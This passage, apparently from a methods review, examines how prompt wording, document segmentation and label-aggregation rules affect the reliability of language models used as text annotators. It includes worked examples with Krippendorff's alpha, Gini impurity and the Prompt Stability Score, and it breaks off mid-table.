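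The evidence for this is weaker than the scores suggest, because the measure gives partial credit for near misses. The sample had 200 statements at each of the six ratings. If the ratings are evenly spaced, a model that gave every statement the same middle rating would be off by 1.5 steps on average. Since the maximum error is 5 steps, it would score 0.70. Llama's average score was 0.709. The average score was stable, but when Liu counted only identical ratings, pairs of prompts agreed on just 46% to 71% of the statements.

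Survey researchers have long known that small changes in phrasing can also shift people's answers. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) note in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* that researchers have mostly assumed, without testing it, that only models are sensitive to the prompt.

### Changing what the prompt contains

Atreja and colleagues collected 362,928 labels from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Falcon-7B. Crowd workers had supplied the reference labels for toxic comments, the sentiment of film reviews, and replies to rumours, while experts had labelled the framing of news headlines about gun violence. The researchers varied whether the prompt included definitions, asked for a label or for a numerical score for each label, asked for an explanation, and was long or short. They measured accuracy and compliance, the share of outputs from which their software could extract a valid answer.

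Adding definitions to the prompt helped GPT-3.5 most on the nine news frames, raising its accuracy from 53% to 68%. Scholars define frames in several ways, so a prompt without the researcher's definition leaves it unclear which one applies. On toxic comments, the gain was under 4 percentage points. PaLM 2's accuracy on the news frames also seemed to improve, from 62% to 76%, but its compliance, the share of texts it labeled as instructed, fell from 40% to under 1%, and the researchers calculated accuracy only from compliant outputs. Reporting accuracy without compliance can make an unusable prompt look like the best one.

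Asking for scores instead of labels usually made results worse. GPT-3.5's accuracy on replies to rumours fell from 70% to 53%. Falcon's compliance on the same task fell from 72% to 17%, often because its scores did not add up to 1.

Asking for an explanation had the most worrying effect. It raised the share of film reviews that GPT-3.5 labelled neutral from 20%, close to the crowd workers' 18%, to 54%, and accuracy fell from 46% to 36%. A researcher using these labels to track public opinion would have reached a different conclusion because of this one request. The software discarded everything after the word "explanation", which suggests that the label came first. If so, the request alone caused the shift, since the model had not yet written any reasoning when it chose "neutral".

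The short prompts are the closest to a test of rewording alone. GPT-3 rewrote each long prompt in roughly half as many words, and the researchers checked that no information was missing. All three models were still less accurate on toxic comments with the short prompts, and PaLM 2's accuracy fell from 85% to 78%. But on film reviews, accuracy was the same or higher with the short prompts. Either the models were sensitive to length and phrasing, or the longer prompts contained useful emphasis that the researchers missed in their check.

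These models were weak annotators. Labelling every reply to a rumour as a "comment" would have matched the crowd workers 84% of the time, while GPT-3.5 averaged 62%. The sizes of the effects are therefore a poor guide to how large they would be in current models. The published version of the study, *What's in a Prompt?* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025), also tested GPT-4o, a stronger model, and reached similar conclusions about scores, short prompts and explanations.

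*Navigating the Prompt Space* (Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim, 2026) looks more closely at what to include in a prompt. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted titles of US congressional bills into policy topics, and separately judged whether survey answers about the country's most important problem were emotional or neutral. Human coders had labelled both sets. The researchers varied whether the prompts included descriptions of the labels, a few labelled examples, and "nudges", which are short notes on particular difficulties. Adding any one of these to a bare list of labels usually brought the biggest improvement. Adding more improved accuracy little and sometimes reduced it.

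Overlap between the components probably explains part of this pattern. The models tended to file bills about abortion under health, whereas the codebook puts them under civil rights, so one nudge stated the rule. But the description of the civil rights label already mentions abortion rights, so the nudge adds less when the prompt includes that description. Because the value of a component depends on what else the prompt contains, testing it in only one version of the prompt can be misleading.

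The nudge for the survey answers instead encouraged the model to match the researchers' expectations about how common each label was. This might improve accuracy, but it also gives the model part of the result the study is supposed to measure. If emotional answers were becoming more common, a model following an old estimate could miss the change.

The number of texts in a prompt also mattered. In more than half of the prompt designs for the bills, GPT-4o or Gemini was more accurate with some larger number of titles per prompt than with one. At 1,000 titles per prompt, performance declined significantly, especially for GPT-4o. A study of rewording should therefore keep this number fixed, because differences that seem to come from the wording may otherwise come from the surrounding texts.

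Nakamura and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both released in 2026. Their prompts had seven components: a role, a definition of the topic, a description of the paper and its data, definitions of the categories, classification rules, alternative wordings of the label, and an instruction to reason step by step. When they varied the prompts, clear classification rules generally increased the models' agreement with the student coders. Assigning a role made relatively little difference.

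That seems to conflict with the business-model study, in which changing the role from investor to environmental activist moved the answers by 69 points, and changing it from founder to activist moved them by 85. But the two studies used different kinds of role. Nakamura and colleagues told the model to act as a topic classifier, which adds almost nothing to a prompt that already contains a codebook. In the business-model study, the role supplied a criterion that the prompt otherwise lacked, because an investor and an activist may have different ideas of what makes a business succeed. A generic role is probably harmless, but a role with a point of view should be included in the codebook.

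The results are weaker evidence about whether reasoning helps, because the printed prompts tell the model to think step by step but also to output only "Yes" or "No". A model that does not produce hidden reasoning before its answer could not follow both instructions.

The background component could bias the annotations in a subtler way. In the climate security task, the annotator learns from the summary of the original paper that permanent members of the UN Security Council are more likely to present climate change as a security issue. If a speech reveals which country is speaking, the annotator could use this finding as a hint and produce annotations that appear to confirm it. The students read the same codebook, so agreement between them and the models would not reveal the problem. It is safer to describe where the texts came from without giving the hypothesis or the results.

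### Is the scoring to blame?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score the answers. If a model answers "the second option" when the scoring software accepts only "B", a correct answer counts as wrong. Some rewordings will cause more of these failures than others, so the model will look unstable even if all its answers are correct. Another common method, which ignores the written answer and picks the option the model gave the highest probability, has a similar weakness.

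They tested seven models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, on six sets of questions. Under probability scoring, the open model Gemma 2's accuracy on one set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each written answer was right, average accuracy was about 90% and the standard deviation was half a point, so nearly all the variation had come from the scoring method.

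For mathematics problems, software that recognised equivalent expressions gave results as stable as a model judge's. Recognising equivalent answers is easier still in annotation, which usually has a short list of permitted labels. The researcher can specify the output format, accept harmless differences such as capitalisation, and count any remaining failures separately.

This objection undermines many older comparisons of accuracy, and format failures may explain part of the spread in Liu's study. But they cannot explain the 35-point rise in the share of film reviews that GPT-3.5 labelled neutral, because at least 98% of the outputs followed the required format whether or not the prompt asked for an explanation.

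Changing the wording of a prompt can also change the labels without changing their accuracy. Suppose two prompts ask the same yes-or-no question about 100 texts and each mislabels ten, so both are 90% accurate. Their labels are identical if they mislabel the same ten texts, but differ on 20 texts if their errors don't overlap.

Hua and colleagues found such cancelling in a human check, in which annotators judged a model's answers to a sample of questions from each set under all 12 prompts. The answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, and a mix of right and wrong for the other 27%. With Gemma 2, the share of consistent questions was 86% for the school science set but 52% for a much harder set of science questions. A steady average is not enough for an annotation project because it needs the individual labels, especially if it will later compare groups of texts.

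Romanou and colleagues found that stronger models were still sensitive to changes in the prompt. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how far accuracy fell. A model judge examined samples of the altered questions, and three expert annotators checked the riskiest changes. All the crucial information was kept in 99.8% of the judged cases. The table gives the largest fall within each group of changes, in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks.

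| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing, deleted or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The larger models were much less affected by stray characters, but all three lost accuracy when words contained errors. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more sensitive to errors. However, in a separate test with typos, missing words and extra spaces, asking Claude to reason step by step reduced its average loss only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

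For annotation, these figures probably overstate the danger. The study changed the exam questions, whereas a researcher normally leaves the documents unchanged and can proofread the instructions. Paraphrase is the closest match to rewording a codebook, and it barely lowered Claude's score. The figures are also worst cases. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, and the lowest of several noisy scores will tend to fall below the baseline even if the changes have no effect. Badly formatted answers may have lowered some scores too, since the models had to reply with a letter. GPT-5 still lost 5.7 points under paraphrase, which is too much to ignore and shows that one strong model can be sensitive to rewording even when another is not.

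The experiment by Nakamura and colleagues is the most relevant evidence for current annotation work because it used real classification tasks and models released as recently as April 2026. For most of the 13 models, small changes to the prompt altered the labels significantly more often on texts the students had disagreed on. A stability test that uses only clear texts will therefore miss much of the variation. The test sample should represent the corpus and contain enough disputed texts to report their results separately.

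## Reading the document whole or in segments

Changing how much text a model reads at once can change its labels, even if the prompt stays the same. Researchers using early models had little choice about this, since GPT-3 accepted only 2,048 tokens. At 150 words a minute, a two-hour interview in English contains about 18,000 words, or roughly 25,000 tokens, and *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) gives the limits of current models as 32,000 to several million tokens. Most researchers can therefore choose whether to give the model a whole document or split it into segments. A model may overlook passages in a long document, but if it reads the document in segments, it may never see two related passages together.

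### What a model can miss in a long document

The simplest problem is that the input may exceed the model's context window, the number of tokens it can take in at one time. The software may then drop the earlier part, and someone working in a chat interface may not notice. The instructions, previous messages and the answer also take up room in the window. Counting words or characters is an unreliable check because models divide text into tokens differently. *ChunkRank* (Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal, 2026) reports that a passage of 512 characters can be anywhere from 100 to 400 tokens.

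Models can also do worse on long inputs that fit easily within their context window. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It also fell when the evidence stood directly before the question, so the distance between them does not fully explain the decline. Performance improved when the model recited the evidence before solving the problem. Researchers could ask a model to quote the evidence before labelling a text, but they would have to test the effect, since asking GPT-3.5 for an explanation sharply changed its labels for film reviews.

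Those tasks differ from annotation because each has one correct answer and a small amount of relevant evidence. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is closer to annotation. It gave models long lists of short texts and asked questions such as which label was the most common, so a model had to label the texts and then count the labels. Most models scored below 50% when the list reached 128,000 tokens. Adding the correct labels to the input raised the scores of four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so the models had more trouble finding and counting the items than labelling them. A researcher who wants to know how often a speaker mentions security should therefore have the model label each passage, then count the labels with ordinary software.

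Some models left many questions unanswered when given 256,000 tokens of input. Gemini 3 Pro used up its output allowance on 45% of the questions before answering, and GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of them, often replying instead that the task was impossible. Newer models may do better, and few documents are this long.

The evidence from annotation itself is mixed. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), the transcripts that models coded correctly were on average 41 to 92 tokens shorter than those they got wrong, though the longer transcripts may simply have been more complicated. *AI Coding with Few-Shot Prompting for Thematic Analysis* (2025) found that human reviewers supported a model's codes about equally often regardless of the length of the passage or its source document.

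For some tasks, a model does not need the whole document. *Beyond Token Limits* (2025) trained a small model to classify texts by policy topic, using only the first 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens of each. The cut-off made no significant difference, perhaps because the topic of a political text is often clear early on. But about 83% of the texts were shorter than 2,048 tokens, so this was a weak test of long documents. The first few minutes of an interview are much less likely to reveal what the person values most.

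### What segmentation can lose

Suppose an interviewee says early on that she moved back to her parents' town. An hour later she says that she hated leaving her job, but her father was ill. A model that reads only the first remark might infer that she values tradition or security. Together, the remarks suggest benevolence, Schwartz's term for caring about the people close to you. If the remarks fall into different segments and neither suggests benevolence alone, no rule for combining the segment labels can recover it.

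Many things that researchers annotate have this property. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) gives the examples of a stance that emerges over several sentences and a relation between characters that emerges over a scene. It also warns that too much irrelevant material can mislead both human and machine annotators.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, divide the possible losses into three parts. They express the score of a segmented system as a share $\rho$ of the ideal score, and write it as a product:

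$$\rho = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{agg}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}$$

The task term is the share of the ideal score that remains if the model answers perfectly on every segment and the best available method combines the answers. It falls when the evidence is split between segments. The aggregation term covers losses from combining the answers imperfectly, and the model term covers mistakes within segments. If the three terms are 0.70, 0.95 and 0.95, multiplying them gives 63% of the ideal score. A better model could raise this to 66.5% at most, because the largest loss comes from splitting the document.

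Xu and colleagues tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on inputs of 128,000 tokens, which they cut into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Chunking made little difference to looking up a stored item, and it helped with summarising, answering questions and finding a number of a given rank in a long list. It hurt when the models had to name a masked character in a script, because the clues were spread over the whole dialogue. None of these tasks is annotation, but inferring a person's values is more like identifying a character from scattered remarks than like looking up a stored item.

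Bertsch and colleagues found a similar loss with transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons. An episode lasts four to five hours, and the players wander off topic, return to earlier events and sometimes revise them. GPT-5 answered questions about what had happened in the game, such as how many spells the characters had cast. When it searched for relevant remarks instead of reading everything, its score fell by 16 points for one episode and 18 for two. Like segmentation, searching separates remarks from their surroundings.

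In the transcripts from *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, one theme, covariance, reversed the usual pattern. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the correctly coded cases were longer than the others. The study suggests that evidence for some relational concepts may be spread over a longer response, and advises against using one rule for every theme.

### Where to cut

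Content analysts call the division of a text into parts "unitizing", and they had to decide how to do it long before language models existed. Kenneth Benoit's teaching slides *CTA Essex Day6* list four approaches:

- physical units, such as a fixed length or time
- syntactical units, such as sentences, paragraphs or chapters
- categorical units, such as every reference to a particular topic
- propositional units, which separate the ideas within a sentence.

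Fixed rules for splitting text are easier to reproduce but do not always produce meaningful units. Another set of Benoit's slides, *Day 3*, uses a computer that cuts text by a set rule as the example of perfect reliability. It uses trained experts who cut text into ideas as the example of validity, but adds a question mark.

The experts in that example are coders who divide party manifestos into "quasi-sentences", each of which should express one political idea. *Right Domain, Wrong Code* (2026) uses 513 manifestos that coders have divided this way. But coders may disagree about where one idea ends. Däubler, Benoit and colleagues (2012), in *Natural Sentences as Valid Units for Coded Political Texts*, cite an Australian sentence about the need for "production sustainability and its matching twin, environmental sustainability". The coder treated it as one unit about protecting the environment,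 but could have split it into one about productivity and one about the environment.

Däubler and colleagues instead ended a unit at every full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or semicolon, and counted each bullet point as a unit. An extract from a British manifesto has 83 units under this kind of rule, but the manifesto project divided it into 112 quasi-sentences. Researchers often measure a party's emphasis on a topic as the share of units about it, so the way a text is divided can change the result even when nobody disagrees about a label.

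A conversation is easy to divide at each change of speaker, but one turn may contain several different moves. *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* (2024) considered dividing turns into "thought units", which are easier to code, but people need almost as long to create them reliably as to do the coding itself. The project eventually used whatever units the original human coders had used, so that the labels could be compared directly. Similarly, when experts have labelled only whole interviews, a researcher can check the model's final label for an interview against theirs, but has no expert labels for the segments.

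Dividing a document by content makes most sense when it contains several unrelated stories. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, asked GPT-4o-mini whether pairs of news documents described the same event. Experts who work on a terrorism database had already sorted the 500 documents into 371 sets, one for each event. Many documents were digests of unrelated incidents, which led the model to make errors. When the model first divided the digests into blocks about single events, its F1 score rose from 0.35 to 0.63. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's matches that were right) and recall (the share of true matches it found). The model also reproduced 203 of the experts' sets exactly, up from 105. This is strong evidence for separating unrelated stories, but it does not show that dividing a continuous interview would help.

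Letting a model choose the cuts also adds variation, because it may cut the same document differently on the next run. Researchers can avoid this by saving the segments and reusing them for every prompt and model.

### Segment length, overlap and memory

Longer segments keep more of the context but give the model more irrelevant text to read. In two of the tasks that Xu and colleagues studied, the best length ranged from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the task and the model. They also tested whether they could find the best length by trying each one on a few randomly chosen documents. Five documents were enough to find a best length for all three models on one set of questions. With only three documents, Llama 3.1 70B would have used segments of 2,000 tokens instead of 16,000 and scored 0.55 instead of 0.63. An annotation project could use the same procedure with expert labels, as long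 as it leaves those documents out of the final evaluation.

Segment length may sometimes matter very little. *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (2026) placed party manifestos on political scales, either by classifying sentences and counting the labels or by predicting a position directly from larger chunks. Chunk size had a surprisingly small effect on performance. The models were trained for this task, so the result may not carry over to a general model that follows a prompt.

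Fixed-length cuts can fall in the middle of an argument, or between a question and its answer. One remedy is overlap, which repeats the end of one segment at the start of the next. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025), a study of long legal documents, instead added an extra segment across every cut, made from the end of one segment and the beginning of the next. Either method can repair a sentence broken by a cut, but neither can bring together remarks that are an hour apart. Xu and colleagues found that an overlap of 1,000 tokens gave Llama 3.1 70B mixed and mostly marginal benefits. Overlap also includes some passages twice, which matters if the researcher later counts or averages the segment labels.

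The researcher must also decide whether to give the model context from earlier in the document. If the model labels every segment independently, a mistake in one cannot affect the next, but a segment that begins "That's why I did it" may be impossible to interpret. Passing on a summary or the earlier labels supplies context, but the model may then keep repeating its early labels. A reasonable compromise is to include the preceding text as background and ask for a label only for the new segment. The prompt must make this distinction clear, or the model may report evidence that appears only in the background.

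### From segment labels to a document label

Suppose a 10,000-word document is split into 20 segments, four of which discuss the concept. The model detects it in each of the four 60% of the time. Under the any-positive rule, the document counts as positive if the model labels at least one segment positive. If the model's errors are independent, it misses all four segments $0.4^4 = 2.6\%$ of the time, so it labels the document correctly in 97% of runs.

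The rule makes errors more likely on documents that do not discuss the concept. If the model wrongly finds the concept in 1% of irrelevant segments, a document with 20 such segments has a $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18%, chance of at least one false positive. The table compares three rules, ignoring any false positives in the first document's other 16 segments.

| The document is positive if | Labelled positive: four relevant segments | Labelled positive: no relevant segments |
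|---|---|---|
| At least one segment is | 97% | 18% |
| At least two segments are | 82% | 2% |
| More than half the segments are | 0% | Almost 0% |

The any-positive rule also makes labels look more stable. If the model read the whole document and detected the concept 60% of the time, repeated runs would often give different answers. With the any-positive rule, 97% of runs give the same answer, although the model is no better at detecting the concept in any one passage. A researcher could also reach 97% without segmentation by running the whole document four times and accepting any positive answer, if the runs were independent.

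Real errors are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands the codebook may make the same mistake in every segment, which makes both the benefit and the harm of segmenting smaller than in the example. But false positives still tend to become more likely as documents get longer. If errors were independent, as in the example, a 1% error rate would give an irrelevant document a 33% chance of a positive label with 40 segments, and a 63% chance with 100. If one party writes longer manifestos than another, it may appear to discuss more topics just because the model had more chances to make a mistake. Adding a segment across every cut would turn 20 segments into 39 and raise the chance of a false positive from 18% to about 32%.

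The any-positive rule suits codebook questions about whether a document mentions something at all. For questions about how prominent a theme is, the share of positive segments is a better measure, though the researcher needs a threshold if the final label is yes or no. A majority vote makes sense when every segment bears on the same question, such as whether a speech is hostile in tone, but it works badly for a theme that takes up a fifth of the document.

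Whatever rule combines the segment labels, the model should be able to answer that a segment contains no relevant evidence. Otherwise it has to choose a label based on small talk, and those labels count as much as the informative ones. Blank answers proved useful in question answering, where Nautiyal and colleagues compared six ways of choosing between answers from different segments. No method that ranked the answers by content reliably beat taking the first answer that was not blank, because the models tended to leave the answer blank when a segment did not contain it. On questions that needed only one passage, segmentation did as well as giving the model the whole text.

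Another option is to give all the segment answers to a model and ask for one final answer. The model can consider context that a vote ignores, but this step adds another prompt whose wording can affect the result. Researchers may also have to ask for more from each segment than they want in the final answer. Xu and colleagues use the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. If the model returns only the second-smallest number from each segment, the right answer may be lost, so it must return the two smallest from each.

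Ranking values raises the same problem. Suppose an interview has two segments, and the model scores the strength of each value out of 10. Security scores 7 in both segments but comes fourth each time, behind values that score 8, 9 and 10 and appear only in that segment. Its total of 14 makes security the strongest value in the interview, but it will be missing from the final prompt if the model reports only the top three values for each segment. Asking the model to score all ten values in each segment avoids this.

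### A direct comparison on scientific articles

Rodriguez, Sanan and colleagues (2025), in *Text Chunking for Document Classification for Urban Systems Management*, compared whole-document processing with segmentation under the any-positive rule. Their documents were 10 articles about digital twins, computer models that mirror a physical system such as a water network. Three researchers who were not experts in the field decided whether each article discussed each of 17 characteristics, including the twin's "fidelity" to the physical system. Their agreement on these 170 yes-or-no decisions, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters), was 0.434.

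The researchers gave the same codebook to three OpenAI models that are now well out of date, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini. The models read either the whole article or one 500-word segment at a time, with no memory of earlier segments, and the researchers ran each version 15 times. Agreement across runs is the average share of the 15 runs that gave the most common answer. For accuracy and recall, the researchers compared the most common answer with the three raters' majority decision. Recall is the share of the raters' positive decisions that the model also marked positive.

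| Model and input | Agreement across runs | Kappa across runs | Accuracy | Recall | Share marked positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole | 74% | 0.91 | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, segments | 88% | 0.60 | 88% | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole | 79% | 0.94 | 78% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini, segments | 80% | 0.64 | 84% | 87% | 79% |
| o1-mini, whole | 64% | 0.66 | 72% | 72% | 66% |
| o1-mini, segments | 90% | 0.63 | 87% | 95% | 90% |

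The last column is not in the study but follows approximately from its accuracy and recall figures.

Segmentation appears to have made o1-mini and GPT-4o much more consistent and to have raised recall for all three models. The study's results table marks the gains in consistency for both GPT-4o and o1-mini as significant at the 1% level, but its text says that only o1-mini improved significantly. On the study's agreement scale, 15 coin flips would average about 60%, so o1-mini's 64% on whole articles is very poor.

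The raters marked 86% of the decisions positive, so a program that always answered "yes" would have had 86% accuracy and 100% recall. With segments, GPT-4o and o1-mini were only slightly more accurate than that, and GPT-4o-mini was less accurate. When the raters said a characteristic was absent, GPT-4o agreed only 48% of the time and o1-mini 45%, the lowest figures of the six set-ups. The any-positive rule would produce this pattern even if the models read segments no better than whole articles.

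The consistency figures also contradict each other. A kappa across runs can never be higher than the average share of runs that match the most common answer, but for whole articles all three kappas are. GPT-4o-mini, for example, has a kappa of 0.94, although only 79% of its runs reportedly matched. At least one of the two measures must therefore differ from the study's description of it. In every row, the reported agreement is within three points of the share marked positive, so it may instead reflect how often the models answered "yes".

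If the kappas are correct, however, segmentation made only o1-mini more consistent. Rough estimates from the kappas and the shares marked positive imply that two runs of o1-mini gave the same answer about 85% of the time on whole articles and 93% on segments. For GPT-4o, the figure would have fallen from about 96% to 92%, and for GPT-4o-mini from about 98% to 88%.

The software that classified the models' answers may have added false positives. It marked a model's short explanation as positive if it found a phrase such as "is mentioned" or "indeed", but it could also match a statement that nothing about the topic is mentioned. The researchers checked 510 explanations, all from whole articles, and found five false positives and four false negatives. That error rate is negligible when a model reads each article once, but with a separate explanation for each of 20 segments, a 1% rate of false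 positives produces the 18% error calculated above. Asking for a fixed label after the explanation would have avoided these errors.

An interview study shows a similar trade-off without an any-positive rule. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used language models to suggest codes for 21 interviews with survivors of firearm violence, which human coders had summarised in 41 initial codes. The models suggested as few as 98 different codes when they read whole interviews, and as many as 16,000 with one way of segmenting them. Reading whole interviews always captured a smaller share of the human codes than reading segments, but the suggested codes were on average 11 to 12% more relevant. Because the models invented codes instead of applying a codebook, the result is only indirect evidence about annotation, but it suggests that models find more when a text is split into more segments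 and also produce more noise.

To find out whether segmentation itself improves the labels, a researcher has to give both methods the same number of chances to produce a positive label. If a document has 20 segments, the researcher could also run the whole document 20 times and apply the same any-positive rule. A gain that appears only with segments would then be evidence that the model reads shorter passages better. The sample should include many documents in which experts agree that the concept is absent, and the researcher should store every segment label to be able to try different rules without running the model again. The researcher should also repeat the comparison with more than one prompt, since prompt wording and segmentation can interact, as in the interview study by Kostina and colleagues.

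## Calculating reliability across configurations

A crossed design can detect interactions between prompt wording and segmentation. The researcher runs every prompt variant with every segmentation on the same documents, and repeats each combination. Six prompt variants, two segmentations and three runs give 36 labels per document. Kostina and colleagues cross four prompts with two segmentations but report no repeated runs.

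If each prompt is run only once, run-to-run variability can be mistaken for prompt sensitivity. Suppose a model labels a borderline document positive 60% of the time, regardless of how the prompt is worded. Single runs of two prompt variants will disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, as often as two runs of the same prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each altered exam question once and attributed up to half of the variance in a model's correctness to the alterations. They call this share an upper bound because it also includes any run-to-run variability.

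Repeated runs are necessary even at temperature zero, because rounding can still change the labels. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measured run-to-run variability with ten runs of one wording and prompt sensitivity with one run of each of 30 wordings at temperature zero. If a model gave fewer than two valid answers in the ten runs, the study recorded its run-to-run variability as undefined, because recording zero would have made a model that refused to answer look perfectly stable.

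### Configurations as raters

Krippendorff's alpha works for configurations as it does for experts, with each configuration counted as one rater. The table shows one run of a model on ten documents, under two prompts and two segmentations.

| Document | Prompt A, whole | Prompt A, segments | Prompt B, whole | Prompt B, segments | Positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 each |
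| 4 to 7 | No | No | No | No | 0 each |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| 9 | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| 10 | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |

Four configurations form six pairs of labels per document, so the ten documents give 60 pairs. Documents 8 and 10 have three disagreeing pairs each and document 9 has four, so the observed disagreement is 10/60, or 0.167. Of the 40 labels, 18 are positive and 22 are negative. They could form 780 pairs, of which 18 × 22 = 396 disagree, so the expected disagreement is 0.508. Alpha is 1 − 0.167/0.508, or about 0.67.

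The crossed design shows which choice caused the disagreement, which alpha alone cannot do. Two pairs of configurations differ only in segmentation, which gives 20 comparisons across the ten documents, and the labels differ in four of them. Two pairs differ only in the prompt, and the labels differ in two of those 20 comparisons. Segmentation therefore seems to matter more, although the repeated runs might show otherwise. If repeated runs of the same configuration also differed in two of 20 comparisons, there would be no sign that the prompt had any effect.

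Other measures provide information that alpha omits. Percent agreement, here 83% (50 of 60 pairs), is most useful for individual pairs of configurations. Prompt A with segments and prompt B with whole documents agree on 70% of the documents, while every other pair agrees on 80% or 90%. Liu reports both the mean and the standard deviation of agreement over all pairs of 20 prompts, because the same mean could come from general instability or from a few odd prompts.

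Gini impurity, which equals $2p(1-p)$ for a document with a share $p$ of positive labels, shows which documents are unstable. It is 0.5 for document 9, 0.375 for documents 8 and 10, and zero for the rest. Its size depends slightly on the number of votes, $n$. The average here is 0.125, but the share of disagreeing pairs is 0.167. Multiplying the Gini impurity by $n/(n-1)$ removes this difference. A comparison of four configurations with six experts should include this correction for both groups.

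The per-label standard deviation measures the spread of one label or score across configurations. For a single yes-or-no label, it equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which carries the same information as the Gini impurity. It is more useful when the codebook has many labels, such as the ten Schwartz values, because it shows which ones the model assigns inconsistently. A label the model rarely assigns will also have a low standard deviation, so the researcher should report how often each label occurs.

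### Rankings

If the answer is a ranked list, exact matching is too strict. Suppose three configurations return these top values for one interview:

- Configuration 1: security, benevolence, tradition
- Configuration 2: security, benevolence, achievement
- Configuration 3: benevolence, security, achievement

Jaccard similarity divides the number of values two lists share by the number of distinct values across both, ignoring order. Configuration 1 shares two of four distinct values with each of the other two configurations, so it scores 0.5 against both. The measure does not correct for chance, and two lists of three values drawn at random from ten would score 0.20 on average.

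Rank-biased overlap takes order into account. It compares the first item of each list, then the first two, then the first three, and averages the shares that match, giving more weight to the top of the list. The shares are 1, 1 and 2/3 between configurations 1 and 2, and 0, 1 and 2/3 between configurations 1 and 3, so the second pair scores lower.

When every configuration ranks all ten values, Kendall's W measures their agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends it, along with intraclass correlation for numerical scores.

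### The Prompt Stability Score

Barrie and colleagues provide a Python package that automates part of this work. Their Prompt Stability Score is Krippendorff's alpha calculated in two ways, both without human labels.

The intra-prompt score came from running one prompt 30 times on the same texts, up to 500 per task, and treating the runs as raters. The package recalculates alpha after each run to show when it settles. It also calculates alpha for each pair of consecutive runs to show short-term swings.

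For the inter-prompt score, a separate model called PEGASUS paraphrases the prompt. Raising PEGASUS's own temperature produces paraphrases further from the original. Barrie and colleagues used 25 temperatures from 0.1 to 5.0, with ten paraphrases at each, and calculated alpha among the prompts at each temperature. They kept the instruction about output format fixed. Alpha is expected to fall at high temperatures because the paraphrases may become garbled. A fall among close paraphrases means that ordinary rewording can change the labels.

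The current version, from May 2026, covers six datasets with two outcomes each. For example, the model classified British party manifestos as left or right, and separately placed them on a ten-point scale. GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, produced most of the labels. Most tasks were highly repeatable with a fixed prompt, but several, including judging the tone of news articles and attitudes to Donald Trump in tweets, were sensitive to close paraphrases of the prompt. The least stable task was guessing how people had voted from profiles that omitted their party and ideology. On that task, the model's answers varied even when the prompt stayed the same.

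Barrie and colleagues use an alpha of 0.8 as a guide, not a strict cutoff. They suggest that the inter-prompt score should stay above 0.8 up to a PEGASUS temperature of about 2. If it does not, the researcher should first check for malformed output. The inter-prompt score varied widely in a task that sorted survey answers about the country's most important problem into numbered categories. Agreement rose sharply when the researchers removed all outputs that were not in the required format, so most of the apparent instability was a formatting problem. The same filter hardly changed the results for the voter profiles, which suggests that the profiles contained too little information.

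*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Across four prompt variants for a set of exam questions, wording accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty in the models' average scores. A fifth variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. Scoring the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the uncertainty to 70%.

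Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, calculate percent agreement twice, first without malformed answers and then with each one counted as a disagreement. They do this because excluding malformed answers can make a model look more reliable than it is. If the two figures differ much, the researcher should fix the output format before drawing conclusions about the prompt.

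The full set of tests by Barrie and colleagues cost about $158 with GPT-3.5. A random 2% of the labels, costing about $3, was enough to recover the basic pattern for most datasets. Long texts cost more. The full set of news articles, at about 480 tokens per request, accounted for $100 of the total, and a two-hour interview is roughly 50 times as long as one of those requests.

Each paraphrase normally runs only once, so the inter-prompt score also includes run-to-run variability. The researcher has to compare it with the intra-prompt score to see how much variability the wording adds. The package does not vary segmentation, but a researcher could run it once for each way of dividing the documents.

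### Dividing the variance

Generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, estimates how much each choice contributes to the variation in the labels. It also predicts how reliable the average of several configurations would be. The method divides the total variance of the labels into components. Suppose a crossed design gives these four:

| Component | Variance | Meaning |
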